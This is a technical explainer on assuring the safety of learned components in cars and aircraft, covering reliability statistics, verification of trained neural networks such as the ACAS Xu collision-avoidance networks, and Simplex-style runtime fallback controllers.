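Some of these difficulties arise whether a component is hand-written or learned. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can fully specify what a component must do. They can do this for a speed limit, but Salay and colleagues, following earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, argue that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable". People learn what counts as a pedestrian partly from examples, and rules capture only some of what they learn. A training set supplies such examples, but it gives the right answer only for the images it contains.

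Engineers can still write parts of the specification. The general requirement to identify pedestrians traces back to the hazard of hitting them. Engineers can specify which ages, clothing, postures and lighting the training data must include, then check the data against that list. They can also specify properties that every pedestrian should have. Salay and colleagues suggest using a height under nine feet to filter out false detections. This rule has exceptions, such as a street performer on stilts, so the filter can also remove a real person.

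They recommend that the standard's requirements depend on the function. The standard can require conventional code for any function that engineers can specify completely. For functions they can't, such as perception, it should call for learning and relax its demand for a complete specification. Low-level control, numerical limits and the rules for switching to a fallback mostly belong in the first group. Prediction belongs largely in the second, since nobody can write down what every person at a kerb will do next. Planning falls partly in each group. A rule can require the car to stop for someone on the crossing, but how gently to brake is partly a matter of preference.

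A hand-written pedestrian detector would have the same incomplete requirement as a learned one. Its code would trace to rules, but those rules wouldn't describe pedestrians properly, so this argument gives no reason to think written perception would be easier to assure. Once perception has supplied a position and a speed, the braking rule has a precise specification again, so the argument doesn't justify learning every part of a system that contains a camera. Any errors in the position and speed still carry over into the braking rule.

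Salay and colleagues also advised against end-to-end learning, such as training a network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Any internal components of such a network form during training and can change with retraining, so assessors have nothing stable to examine. They also cited research showing that end-to-end training sometimes needs exponentially more data than a system with a programmed structure. The objection is weaker for the designs that Waymo and GM now describe, which keep some readable outputs between stages, but it still applies to the embeddings that pass alongside those outputs.

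A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 for components trained on labelled examples and proposed new requirements to fill gaps. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262 and on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as low sun blinding a camera. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a life cycle for datasets, from requirements through collection and labelling to maintenance. It also covers safety analysis of trained models, monitoring after release, and a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

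This gives developers a recognised way to do much of what Salay and colleagues had asked for, but it can't provide a complete definition of a pedestrian. Developers instead have to argue that the data are good enough and make the statistical claim that the remaining errors are rare enough.

### How many failure-free hours are enough

Suppose a component fails at random, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. After a clean run of $n$ hours, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

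$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The same formula applies to separate trials. In Chae and colleagues' simulations, the car hit nobody in 10,000 crossings at each of the longer warning times. For any one of those warning times, the result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3 in 10,000 crossings.

A common target for the most dangerous failures in an airliner is one per billion flight hours. To show that rate by testing alone, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one system or 342 years on 1,000 identical systems. If one failure occurred during the test, they would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

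Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using an even stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

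Software usually improves during testing, and Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how long it would take to reach the target. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after programmers had removed one bug to 0.08% after they had removed six. If removing each further bug reduced the rate by the same proportion, and the program handled ten inputs a second, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The times are this long because the remaining bugs cause failures so rarely that testers hardly ever see them. A driving company whose crash rate is falling steeply faces the same difficulty if it wants to claim that its next version will almost never fail.

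### Deaths per mile

The target for cars is easier to test because human drivers set a lower standard. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. This is the same $3/n$ calculation, with miles in place of hours. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At that speed, the human rate is about one death per 3.7 million hours, so demonstrating it takes roughly 1/270 of the test hours needed for one failure per billion hours.

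The 275 million miles seemed out of reach in 2016, when Google's self-driving car project had driven about 1.3 million. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reported 220.6 million driverless miles through March 2026 and 271.3 million through June. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

That doesn't settle the comparison, because the calculation requires miles without a death and Waymo's main safety categories combine deaths with serious injuries. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The miles also come from several versions of Waymo's software, and the human figure covers all US roads and vehicles, including motorcycles.

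The evidence is much stronger for injuries, as Kalra and Paddock expected. They calculated that a few million failure-free miles would be enough, because injuries are far more common than deaths. Waymo's cars have injured people, so the formula for failure-free miles doesn't apply directly, but the reduction in injuries is too large for chance to be a good explanation. Waymo explains in its methodology that a large difference takes far fewer miles to establish statistically than a small one, even though people drive trillions of miles a year.

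Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring a self-driving fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving if the rate were close to that of human drivers. About 96 people would die over that distance. At its pace in spring 2026, Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far, though its fleet is growing.

### The same limit for written software

Defenders of learned components can reply that this arithmetic applies equally to hand-written software. Butler and Finelli were writing about conventional programs. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that only fairly modest claims about software reliability can be justified scientifically. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a safety standard that omits methods for predicting reliability from development data because nobody could have confidence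 in the results. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. Ashmore (2014), however, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can usefully quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

If regulators required 3 billion failure-free hours of testing for every component, they would have to reject hand-written flight software too. They accept that software because its developers followed a disciplined process, kept it simple enough to review, and in some cases proved that it met its specification.

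These grounds are strong for short written components, such as a braking formula or a speed limiter, but weaker for large ones. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start, and that reliability analysis needs a small number of components with simple interactions. A planner as large as Tesla's old one doesn't obviously meet those conditions. Its engineers could trace and test individual rules but would struggle to prove that the rules always worked well together. For such a planner, the advantage over a network rests mainly on trust in the development process. That trust is limited because no feasible experiment can show that a particular development method produces software that fails only once per billion hours. Butler and Finelli concede that the choice between rival methods at that level of reliability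 must rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

Redundancy can be relied on to get around the limit only if the redundant programs fail independently. If three programs each fail independently once in a million runs and a voter follows the majority, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that three such programs, running once a second, would have about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be as high as one in a hundred. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

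Salay and colleagues also suggest running several pedestrian detectors with different models and training data, and treating disagreement between them as a warning. This should catch some errors, but a person in dark clothes at night is hard to detect with any camera, so developers can't multiply the detectors' error rates to estimate how often they will all fail.

Fallback controllers are more promising because engineers can test them in just the situations where they are needed. Suppose the main controller hands over once in 10,000 hours. The fallback can then fail once in 100,000 handovers and the pair will still meet the target of one failure per billion hours. Demonstrating this takes 300,000 handovers without a failure, or about 5,000 hours of testing if each lasts a minute. But the tests must resemble the situations in which the main controller hands over. If it tends to fail in heavy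 spray behind lorries, 300,000 handovers on a dry road are very weak evidence that the fallback will work.

### Simulation and generalisation bounds

Simulation makes it practical to run far more test hours. Butler and Finelli assumed that few projects could afford to test more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant computer. A developer today could run 100,000 simulations at ten times real speed and accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. Simulation also lets engineers concentrate on dangerous moments, such as a child running out between parked cars, instead of years of empty road.

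A failure-rate bound obtained in simulation applies only to the simulated world. If the simulator leaves out something that causes a real failure once in ten million hours, even 3 billion simulated hours will never reveal it, and engineers can't rule out such omissions without real data on equally rare events. To convert a simulated failure rate into a real one, they also need to know how often each dangerous situation occurs on real roads. Making the simulator accurate enough is manageable for low-level control, because engineers understand brakes and tyres well and can measure them on a track. It is harder for perception, because the simulator has to reproduce everything about an image that might mislead the network. Simulation is therefore better at finding perception failures than at showing that they are rare.

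Generalisation bounds take a mathematical route. They limit how much worse a network can perform on new inputs than on the examples it has already seen. The European aviation regulator includes quantified bounds among its objectives for learned components, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report. A simple textbook version holds with 95% confidence:

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln 20}{2m}}$$

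Here $m$ is the number of training examples and $N$ is the number of different networks that training could have produced. A larger $N$ weakens the bound because it is more likely that one of those networks fits the examples by luck. If each of the 23,000 weights in the braking network takes up 32 bits, $N$ is $2^{736{,}000}$ and $\ln N$ is about 510,000. Limiting the second term to one percentage point would then take about 2.6 billion examples, even though the network is tiny by modern standards. Researchers have sharper bounds, but even a 1% error rate would be far from one failure per billion hours.

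Engineers can avoid the dependence on $N$ by testing the finished network on fresh examples, for which the bound is again $3/n$. Three million new images without a missed pedestrian would support a claim of at most one miss per million images. Both calculations assume that the examples are independent and come from the same mix of situations the car will meet in use. Successive video frames are not independent, since a detector that misses someone in one frame will probably miss them in the next. A new city, a snowfall or a new style of electric scooter can change the mix of situations.

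## Mathematical proofs about trained networks

Formal verification can rule out a particular failure altogether, which neither testing nor statistical bounds can do. It works on networks because their weights are fixed after training, so a trained network is a mathematical function.

Most proofs about networks show that every input in a chosen region produces an output in an allowed set. For Chae and colleagues' braking network, the region could be every speed from 10 to 14 m/s combined with every pedestrian position 5 to 15 metres ahead in the car's lane. The requirement could be that "no braking" never gets the highest of the four scores. Someone has to write the region and the allowed outputs as inequalities, so proofs are most useful for low-level control, numerical limits, fallback controllers and planning decisions that depend on a few numbers.

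### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Here is a network with one input, two such units and one output:

$$y = \text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2$$

Suppose $y$ is a braking command, so it must never be negative. Trying $x$ = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 gives outputs of 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. None of these is negative, but infinitely many inputs remain untested.

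Interval arithmetic covers all the possible inputs at once by replacing each number with the range it could take. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The second unit receives a value between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2, which doesn't rule out a negative command.

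This range is correct but too wide. To output −1, the network would need $x = 0$ in the first unit and $x = 2$ in the second at the same time. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same $x$.

Splitting the range at $x = 1$ gives two cases. At or below 1, the second unit outputs zero, so $y = x$, which lies between 0 and 1. Above 1, both units pass on what they receive, so $y = x - (x - 1) = 1$. The two cases cover the whole range, and $y$ is not negative in either, so the network can never output a negative command.

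### How the tools search

Verification programs automate these steps with a method called branch and bound. The program first calculates a range for the output over the whole region. If that range satisfies the requirement, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the program searches for a counterexample, an input whose actual output breaks the requirement. If it finds none, it splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each part. It can split the problem by dividing the input region or by treating the "on" and "off" cases of one unit separately.

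The most successful tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how it combines branch and bound with "linear bound propagation", which encloses each unit's output between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. In the small network, the first unit outputs exactly $x$, and the second unit's output never rises above the line $x/2$ between 0 and 2. So $y$ is at least $x - x/2 = x/2$, which is never negative. This proves the requirement without any split, because the bounds are written in terms of $x$.

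The α in the name refers to the slopes of these lines. The tool can draw the line $\alpha(x-1)$ below the second unit's output with any slope from 0 to 1. With a slope of 0, it can prove only that $y$ is at most 2, while a slope of 1 gives the exact upper bound of 1. In a large network, the tool improves many such slopes at once, in small steps like those of training. The β refers to a technique for calculating the next bounds using what each split has established, such as "this unit is on".

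Straight-line bounds are still inexact. At $x = 1$, the lower bound on the small network's output is 0.5, while the true output is 1. In a deeper network, the error in one layer's bounds increases the error in the next, until the tool has to split the problem into cases. Each unit that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, just as it doubles the combinations of branches in test coverage. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), this growth limits how large a network the basic approach can handle.

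The worst case is rare in practice. Within a narrow input region, most units are always on or always off, and fixing the states of a few others often determines the rest. The time a proof takes therefore depends on the width of the region and how the network was trained, as well as on the network's size. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network.

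### ACAS Xu: one table, 45 networks and ten properties

Katz and colleagues developed their program, Reluplex, around a real aviation system, ACAS Xu, which helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions by turning. ACAS Xu has five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second).

The system's decisions originally came from a table. Developers wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might move during an encounter, and a computer used it to calculate a score for every advisory in every situation. The table still counts as a written component because anyone can look up what the system will advise. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes and that a version about 180 times smaller still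 exceeds 2 gigabytes. The paper gives 512 megabytes as the memory of a recent flight management computer.

Researchers compressed the table into 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude. It takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), passes them through 300 ReLUs in six layers, and outputs a score for each advisory. The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score.

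Earlier assessments of the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks, which respond to a continuous range of inputs and could give a bad advisory somewhere between the tested points.

Reluplex searches for an input that breaks a requirement. It starts with trial values for all the units and lets some of them temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one at a time and splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only after repairing that unit five times. Katz and colleagues first compared it with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, with a four-hour limit per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, each in about a minute and a half or less, while none of the other solvers solved more than three.

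The researchers then wrote ten properties that the networks should have. Two of them forbid "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested. A third requires a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left, and Reluplex proved it for the one network concerned. A fourth limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, averaging 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on a property that forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. Proving another property took 50 hours.

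Two properties were false. One required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the other aircraft is distant and slower, and Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the danger has passed. It was useful to learn that a seemingly obvious requirement was too strict, but a less careful team could explain away a real defect the same way.

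The ten properties describe only a small part of what the networks do, so a network could satisfy all ten and still differ from the original table in thousands of other situations.

### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has compared verification tools on shared problems, using computers of equal cost and fixed time limits. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

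Verification tools can now quickly solve the ACAS Xu problems that took Reluplex hours or days. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds per combination, and many of the proofs took about two seconds. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement. Networks of this size are now easier to repair, because engineers who retrain one can recheck its properties within minutes.

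The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the other problems, from the smallest network to the largest.

| Network | Approximate number of weights | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller, checked for stability | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for various machines | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small image classifiers of the "transformer" type | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
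| Controller for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45, with no proofs |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, yet the tool settled every problem about it. Some of those problems allow only a few pixels to change, which leaves most units fixed. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The percentages don't measure the share of real safety requirements that tools can prove, because the people who proposed several of these problem sets removed the cases that simple methods could settle, to make the competition harder.

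Verification tools are programs and can have bugs. Counting missing counterexamples as incorrect, Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect answer for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. False proofs can also be hard to catch. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems but settled only 49 of the 200 problems about classifiers with 100 categories. ACT may be strong on transformers, but the transformer set contains almost no problems with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would look just as good.

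The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was largely the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, and took its developers two months to create. It settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output its proofs in a form that a separate program can check. Whether a person or an AI wrote the tool, engineers would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler.

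### A table of the network's mistakes

The original ACAS Xu table specifies the right advisory at every point on its grid, so engineers don't have to choose ten properties. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used this fact in a design called a Safety Net. They applied it to HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems based on early prototypes from the same family. HCAS advises an aircraft to turn, and VCAS advises it to climb or descend. The HCAS table has about 2.2 million grid points, and the VCAS table has about 36.5 million.

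The team trained 40 small networks to reproduce the HCAS table and nine for VCAS. They trained and tested on the same data, which is harmless here because the data contain every input that the networks will ever receive. In most machine learning, it would be a serious mistake. After training, the team ran the networks on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network's advisory was wrong. In flight, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and uses the stored advisory if there is one for that point. Otherwise, it uses the network's advisory.

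The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is. A less accurate network only makes the table of corrections longer, so the team could choose a design for its memory use alone. They varied the type of unit and the number of layers and units per layer, and found that three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 units each worked best. Larger networks gave less consistent results without reliably reducing the number of corrections.

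In the final systems, the networks alone were right at an average of 99.65% of grid points for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS. That leaves about 7,500 corrections for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. The whole HCAS Safety Net takes up 4.76 MiB (a MiB is about a million bytes), mostly for the networks, and the VCAS version takes up 222.83 MiB, nearly all for corrections. The team compares these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X would need if it used only tables, about 860 times the HCAS size and 18 times the VCAS size. An ordinary desktop processor produced an advisory in less than 0.05 milliseconds on average, and ACAS X needs a new one only about once a second.

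The comparison with 4 GiB favors the method because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than ACAS X. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second (about 220 km/h), while the full standard covers speeds up to 600 knots (about 1,100 km/h). The team estimates that each of the 40 parts of a full-range turning system would have about 1.2 billion grid points instead of 53,792. They present their results as a demonstration of the method and don't claim that a certified system would be this small.

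A more relevant comparison is with a plain table for the same reduced system. The software needs only the best advisory at each grid point, which fits in one byte, and a table stored in grid order needs no coordinates. The table would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than either Safety Net. The team expects that more compact storage could shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but a plain table with two advisories packed into each byte would need about 17 MiB. So the networks save little or no memory for these two systems.

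Storing a network and its corrections instead of the table might save a lot of memory at full scale. If the network still got 99.65% of points right and each correction took 13 bytes, as in the team's proposed compact format for HCAS, the corrections would need about 0.05 bytes per grid point instead of one byte. But a table that covers all speeds may be harder to learn, and the study didn't test this.

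The other important limit is that the guarantee applies only at grid points. The HCAS grid has 41 values for each of its two angles, or roughly one every 9 degrees. Between grid points, the Safety Net uses the nearest one, whereas the original table-based systems blend the scores of neighbouring points. An earlier study by Damour and colleagues (2021), which Christensen and colleagues build on, used verification tools to prove agreement across continuous boxes instead of at separate points, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and the moment when vertical separation has already been lost.

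The DLR team argues that a Safety Net meets several of the European aviation regulator's objectives for learned components. It is also easy to repair, because an engineer can correct one advisory by adding one entry, without changing the weights. But it works only where somebody has already calculated the right answer for every input. The network compresses those answers and can't improve on them, so the design gives up the main reason for using learning in a planner.

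### Proofs about the network and the machine together

A network can give the required advisory every time and still fail to prevent a collision, because the outcome also depends on how the aircraft move. To prove that a machine stays safe, engineers have to analyze the network together with a model of the machine. The combined system is called a closed loop because the network's output changes the machine's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input.

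The small network from earlier can serve as a speed controller. Let $x$ be how far a car is above its target speed, in metres per second, and let $y$ be the braking command. Full braking takes off 0.5 m/s in each time step:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x - 0.5\,y$$

Reachability analysis calculates the set of all states the machine could be in after each step. Suppose the car starts $x$ m/s too fast, where $x$ is between 0 and 2. If $x$ is at most 1, the command equals $x$ and the excess speed halves, to between 0 and 0.5. If $x$ is above 1, the command is 1 and the excess falls by 0.5, to between 0.5 and 1.5. The car is therefore at most 1.5 m/s too fast after one step, 1 m/s after two, and 0.5 m/s after three.

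Interval arithmetic alone would again give ranges that are too wide. If the program does not track how the command depends on the speed, it calculates a range of −0.5 to 2 after the first step, and the upper limit never comes down. Much of the work on reachability tools aims to describe sets of states more accurately than simple ranges do. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, can analyse how a network that keeps a car at a safe distance behaves over a chosen period. Christensen and colleagues note that researchers have also proved that HCAS and VCAS networks avoid collisions in a closed loop.

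A Lyapunov function can show that a machine will settle at its target without tracing the machine's motion step by step. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that falls as the machine moves, like the height of a ball rolling down into a bowl. For the speed controller, $x^2$ is a Lyapunov function because each braking step reduces any excess speed. The car therefore approaches its target speed from any starting point in the range, however long that takes.

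Engineers can often find a Lyapunov function for a simple controller by hand, but a neural network usually needs a more complicated one. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, train two networks together, one to control the machine and one to serve as its Lyapunov function $V$. They first use recorded data to estimate a model of how the machine's state $x$ changes. The two networks must then satisfy two conditions at every state in a bounded region, apart from the target:

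$$V(x) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{dV}{dt} < 0$$

Training penalises violations of these conditions at sampled states, and a search for the worst violations supplies new samples. A solver then checks the whole region, including states between the samples. This check is difficult close to the target, where both quantities approach zero and tiny numerical errors matter. Hu and colleagues therefore exclude a small ball around the target from the check and prove stability there using a linear approximation of the machine. If both proofs succeed, the machine will reach its target from any state inside a contour of $V$ that fits within the region.

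The Lyapunov function can be learned without weakening the proof, provided that the check is sound. If the function is wrong, the solver will either find a state where one of the conditions fails or be unable to complete the proof.

A barrier certificate proves that a machine never enters an unsafe state, whether or not it settles anywhere. It is a function that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe one, and can't change from zero or negative to positive as the machine moves. For the speed controller, $x - 2$ proves that the car will never be more than 2 m/s too fast. The 2026 competition included 12 problems about learned safety certificates, a closely related kind of function, for machines with two to six state variables. For each problem, the tools had to check that the states marked as safe really were safe and that the machine couldn't leave them. α,β-CROWN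 proved that six of the certificates were correct and found counterexamples showing that the other six were wrong.

The competition's drone problems concern a learned controller with a learned Lyapunov function. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, while no other tool settled more than nine. Kaulen and colleagues reported that a new technique for discarding parts of the problem early had cut the time for verifying Lyapunov functions by more than half. But these networks have only a few hundred to a few thousand weights and take only a few numbers as input. They resemble low-level controllers much more than the large planning networks that driving companies use.

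### Images, wrong models and rounding

Researchers have no specification for camera images, so they prove a weaker property, that the network's answer for one photograph stays the same when any of its pixels become slightly lighter or darker. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 66 of 72 such problems for a simplified object detector with images of 52 by 52 pixels. Each proof covers only one photograph and its near-copies, so it does not show that the network will detect a different pedestrian.

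The permitted changes can be extremely small. In one set of problems, the task is to determine whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. For the traffic-sign networks, the tools found many counterexamples but no proofs.

Developers can train a network in a way that makes such proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small images into ten categories. One network classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 2 steps out of 255 would not change the answer. When developers trained the same type of network to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, accuracy fell to 57% and the share of images with a proof fell to 35%.

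Another approach, used for the taxiing aircraft in the competition, adds a second network that generates the camera-based controller's input images. This generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces the image the camera would capture. Engineers can then describe the input region in terms of position and heading. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 problems. But the proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so they don't apply to low sun reflecting off a wet taxiway if the generator never produces such an image.

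Closed-loop proofs also depend on the model of the machine. On a steep descent, gravity might add 0.6 m/s to the car's speed in each step. Full braking removes only 0.5 m/s, so once the brakes reach their limit, the excess speed grows by 0.1 m/s per step. The proof for the level road is still mathematically valid, but it no longer describes the car. Hu and colleagues' method allows for errors in the recorded data but assumes that engineers know which mathematical terms could appear in the machine's equations. In the drone problems, another neural network approximates the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to that approximation. Hand-written controllers have the same weakness, as the braking formula on ice shows.

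A proof may also fail to hold for a network running on a computer, because many verification tools model exact arithmetic while computers round. With exact arithmetic, the small network outputs 1 for every $x$ of 1 or more. With the 32-bit numbers that many networks use, an input of 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer can't represent 99,999,999 and rounds it up to 100,000,000 before subtracting. Verification tools also round in their own calculations. Katz and colleagues used fast rounded arithmetic in Reluplex and monitored the accumulated error, but they acknowledged that this didn't guarantee correct results.

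The 2026 results contain a probable case of this problem in adaptive cruise control. On 50 problems about that function, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT, the third-placed tool, each found 17 counterexamples. At least one problem therefore received both a proof and a counterexample, and the organisers didn't mark either answer as wrong. Their rules allow this when a counterexample breaks the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, which is small enough for rounding to decide the outcome. Engineers can guard against such cases by proving a slightly stricter requirement than they need, with a margin larger than any rounding error on the computer that will run the network.

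## Proofs about a written check placed around a learned controller

Large planning networks that drive from video are poorly suited to formal proofs about their behavior. Engineers can instead add a smaller hand-written component that can overrule the network. The proof then covers the limits, runtime checks, fallback controllers and switching between controllers, and it must hold whatever the network outputs.

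### Switching to a simpler controller

The best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, was developed in the 1990s to make upgrades to industrial control software less risky. It did not involve neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never adopted a better production process, partly because the last attempt to change the code had stopped the plant.

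The usual protection was to run identical software on several computers and follow the majority. Like Tesla's paired chips, this protects against a broken computer but not against a design error. It also makes upgrades awkward. With three computers, a new version installed on one is always outvoted, however good it is, and a new version installed on two can bring the system down if it has a bug.

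Sha and colleagues instead paired two different controllers, which can issue different commands as long as both keep the machine within its safety limits. The main controller performs well but hasn't been verified. The fallback is simple and verified, as is the decision module that chooses which of them controls the machine. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a process used in making semiconductors. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) considered a main controller trained by reinforcement learning.

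For example, a car is approaching a stationary lorry. Its main controller is a neural network, and its fallback brakes at 4 m/s². Engineers first define the admissible states, which here are all combinations of distance and speed at which the car has not hit the lorry. A crash may already be unavoidable in an admissible state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour.

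Engineers therefore work out which states are recoverable, meaning states from which the fallback can take over and keep the machine admissible from then on. For the car's state to be recoverable, its stopping distance, $v^2/(2 \times 4)$, must be shorter than the distance to the lorry. At 50 km/h the stopping distance is 24.1 metres.

The decision module has to switch a little earlier than that because it checks the state only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second and the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the car could travel 1.4 metres and gain 0.2 m/s before the next check, which would lengthen its stopping distance to 24.8 metres. The module must therefore switch at 26.2 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general technique of shrinking the set of recoverable states by the most that the state can change in one time step.

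The guarantee is that the machine never leaves the admissible states, whatever the main controller does. It needs all of these assumptions:

- The machine starts in a recoverable state.
- From every recoverable state, the fallback keeps the machine recoverable. Engineers have proved this for a model that covers the real machine, including slopes, wind and worn brakes.
- The decision module knows the machine's state to within an error that its safety margin covers.
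- The margin also covers the most that the state can change before the next check, under any command the main controller could give.
- The decision module and the fallback run correctly and on time in every cycle.
- The brakes and steering obey the fallback, and the main controller can't bypass the switch.
- Other road users or aircraft stay within the limits that the model assumes for them.
- None of the states that engineers have defined as admissible is actually dangerous.

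The proof has two cases at each check. Either the main controller's command will leave the machine in a recoverable state, or the fallback takes over while the machine is still recoverable. In both cases the machine is recoverable at the next check, where the same argument applies.

None of the proof's assumptions concerns the quality of the main controller, so it can have billions of weights, and developers can retrain it every week without repeating the proof. In one demonstration by Sha and colleagues, audience members inserted whatever bugs they liked into the software of a controller balancing an upright pendulum, but could not make it perform worse than before. Hobbs and colleagues caution, though, that this kind of check doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

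### Finding the recoverable states

Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, for example by finding a Lyapunov function for the fallback and using a contour that lies inside the admissible region. This may be impractical for complicated machines, so the software can instead simulate the fallback during operation and check whether the simulated path stays within safe states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies describing the recoverable region as the main constraint on designing a safe switching rule.

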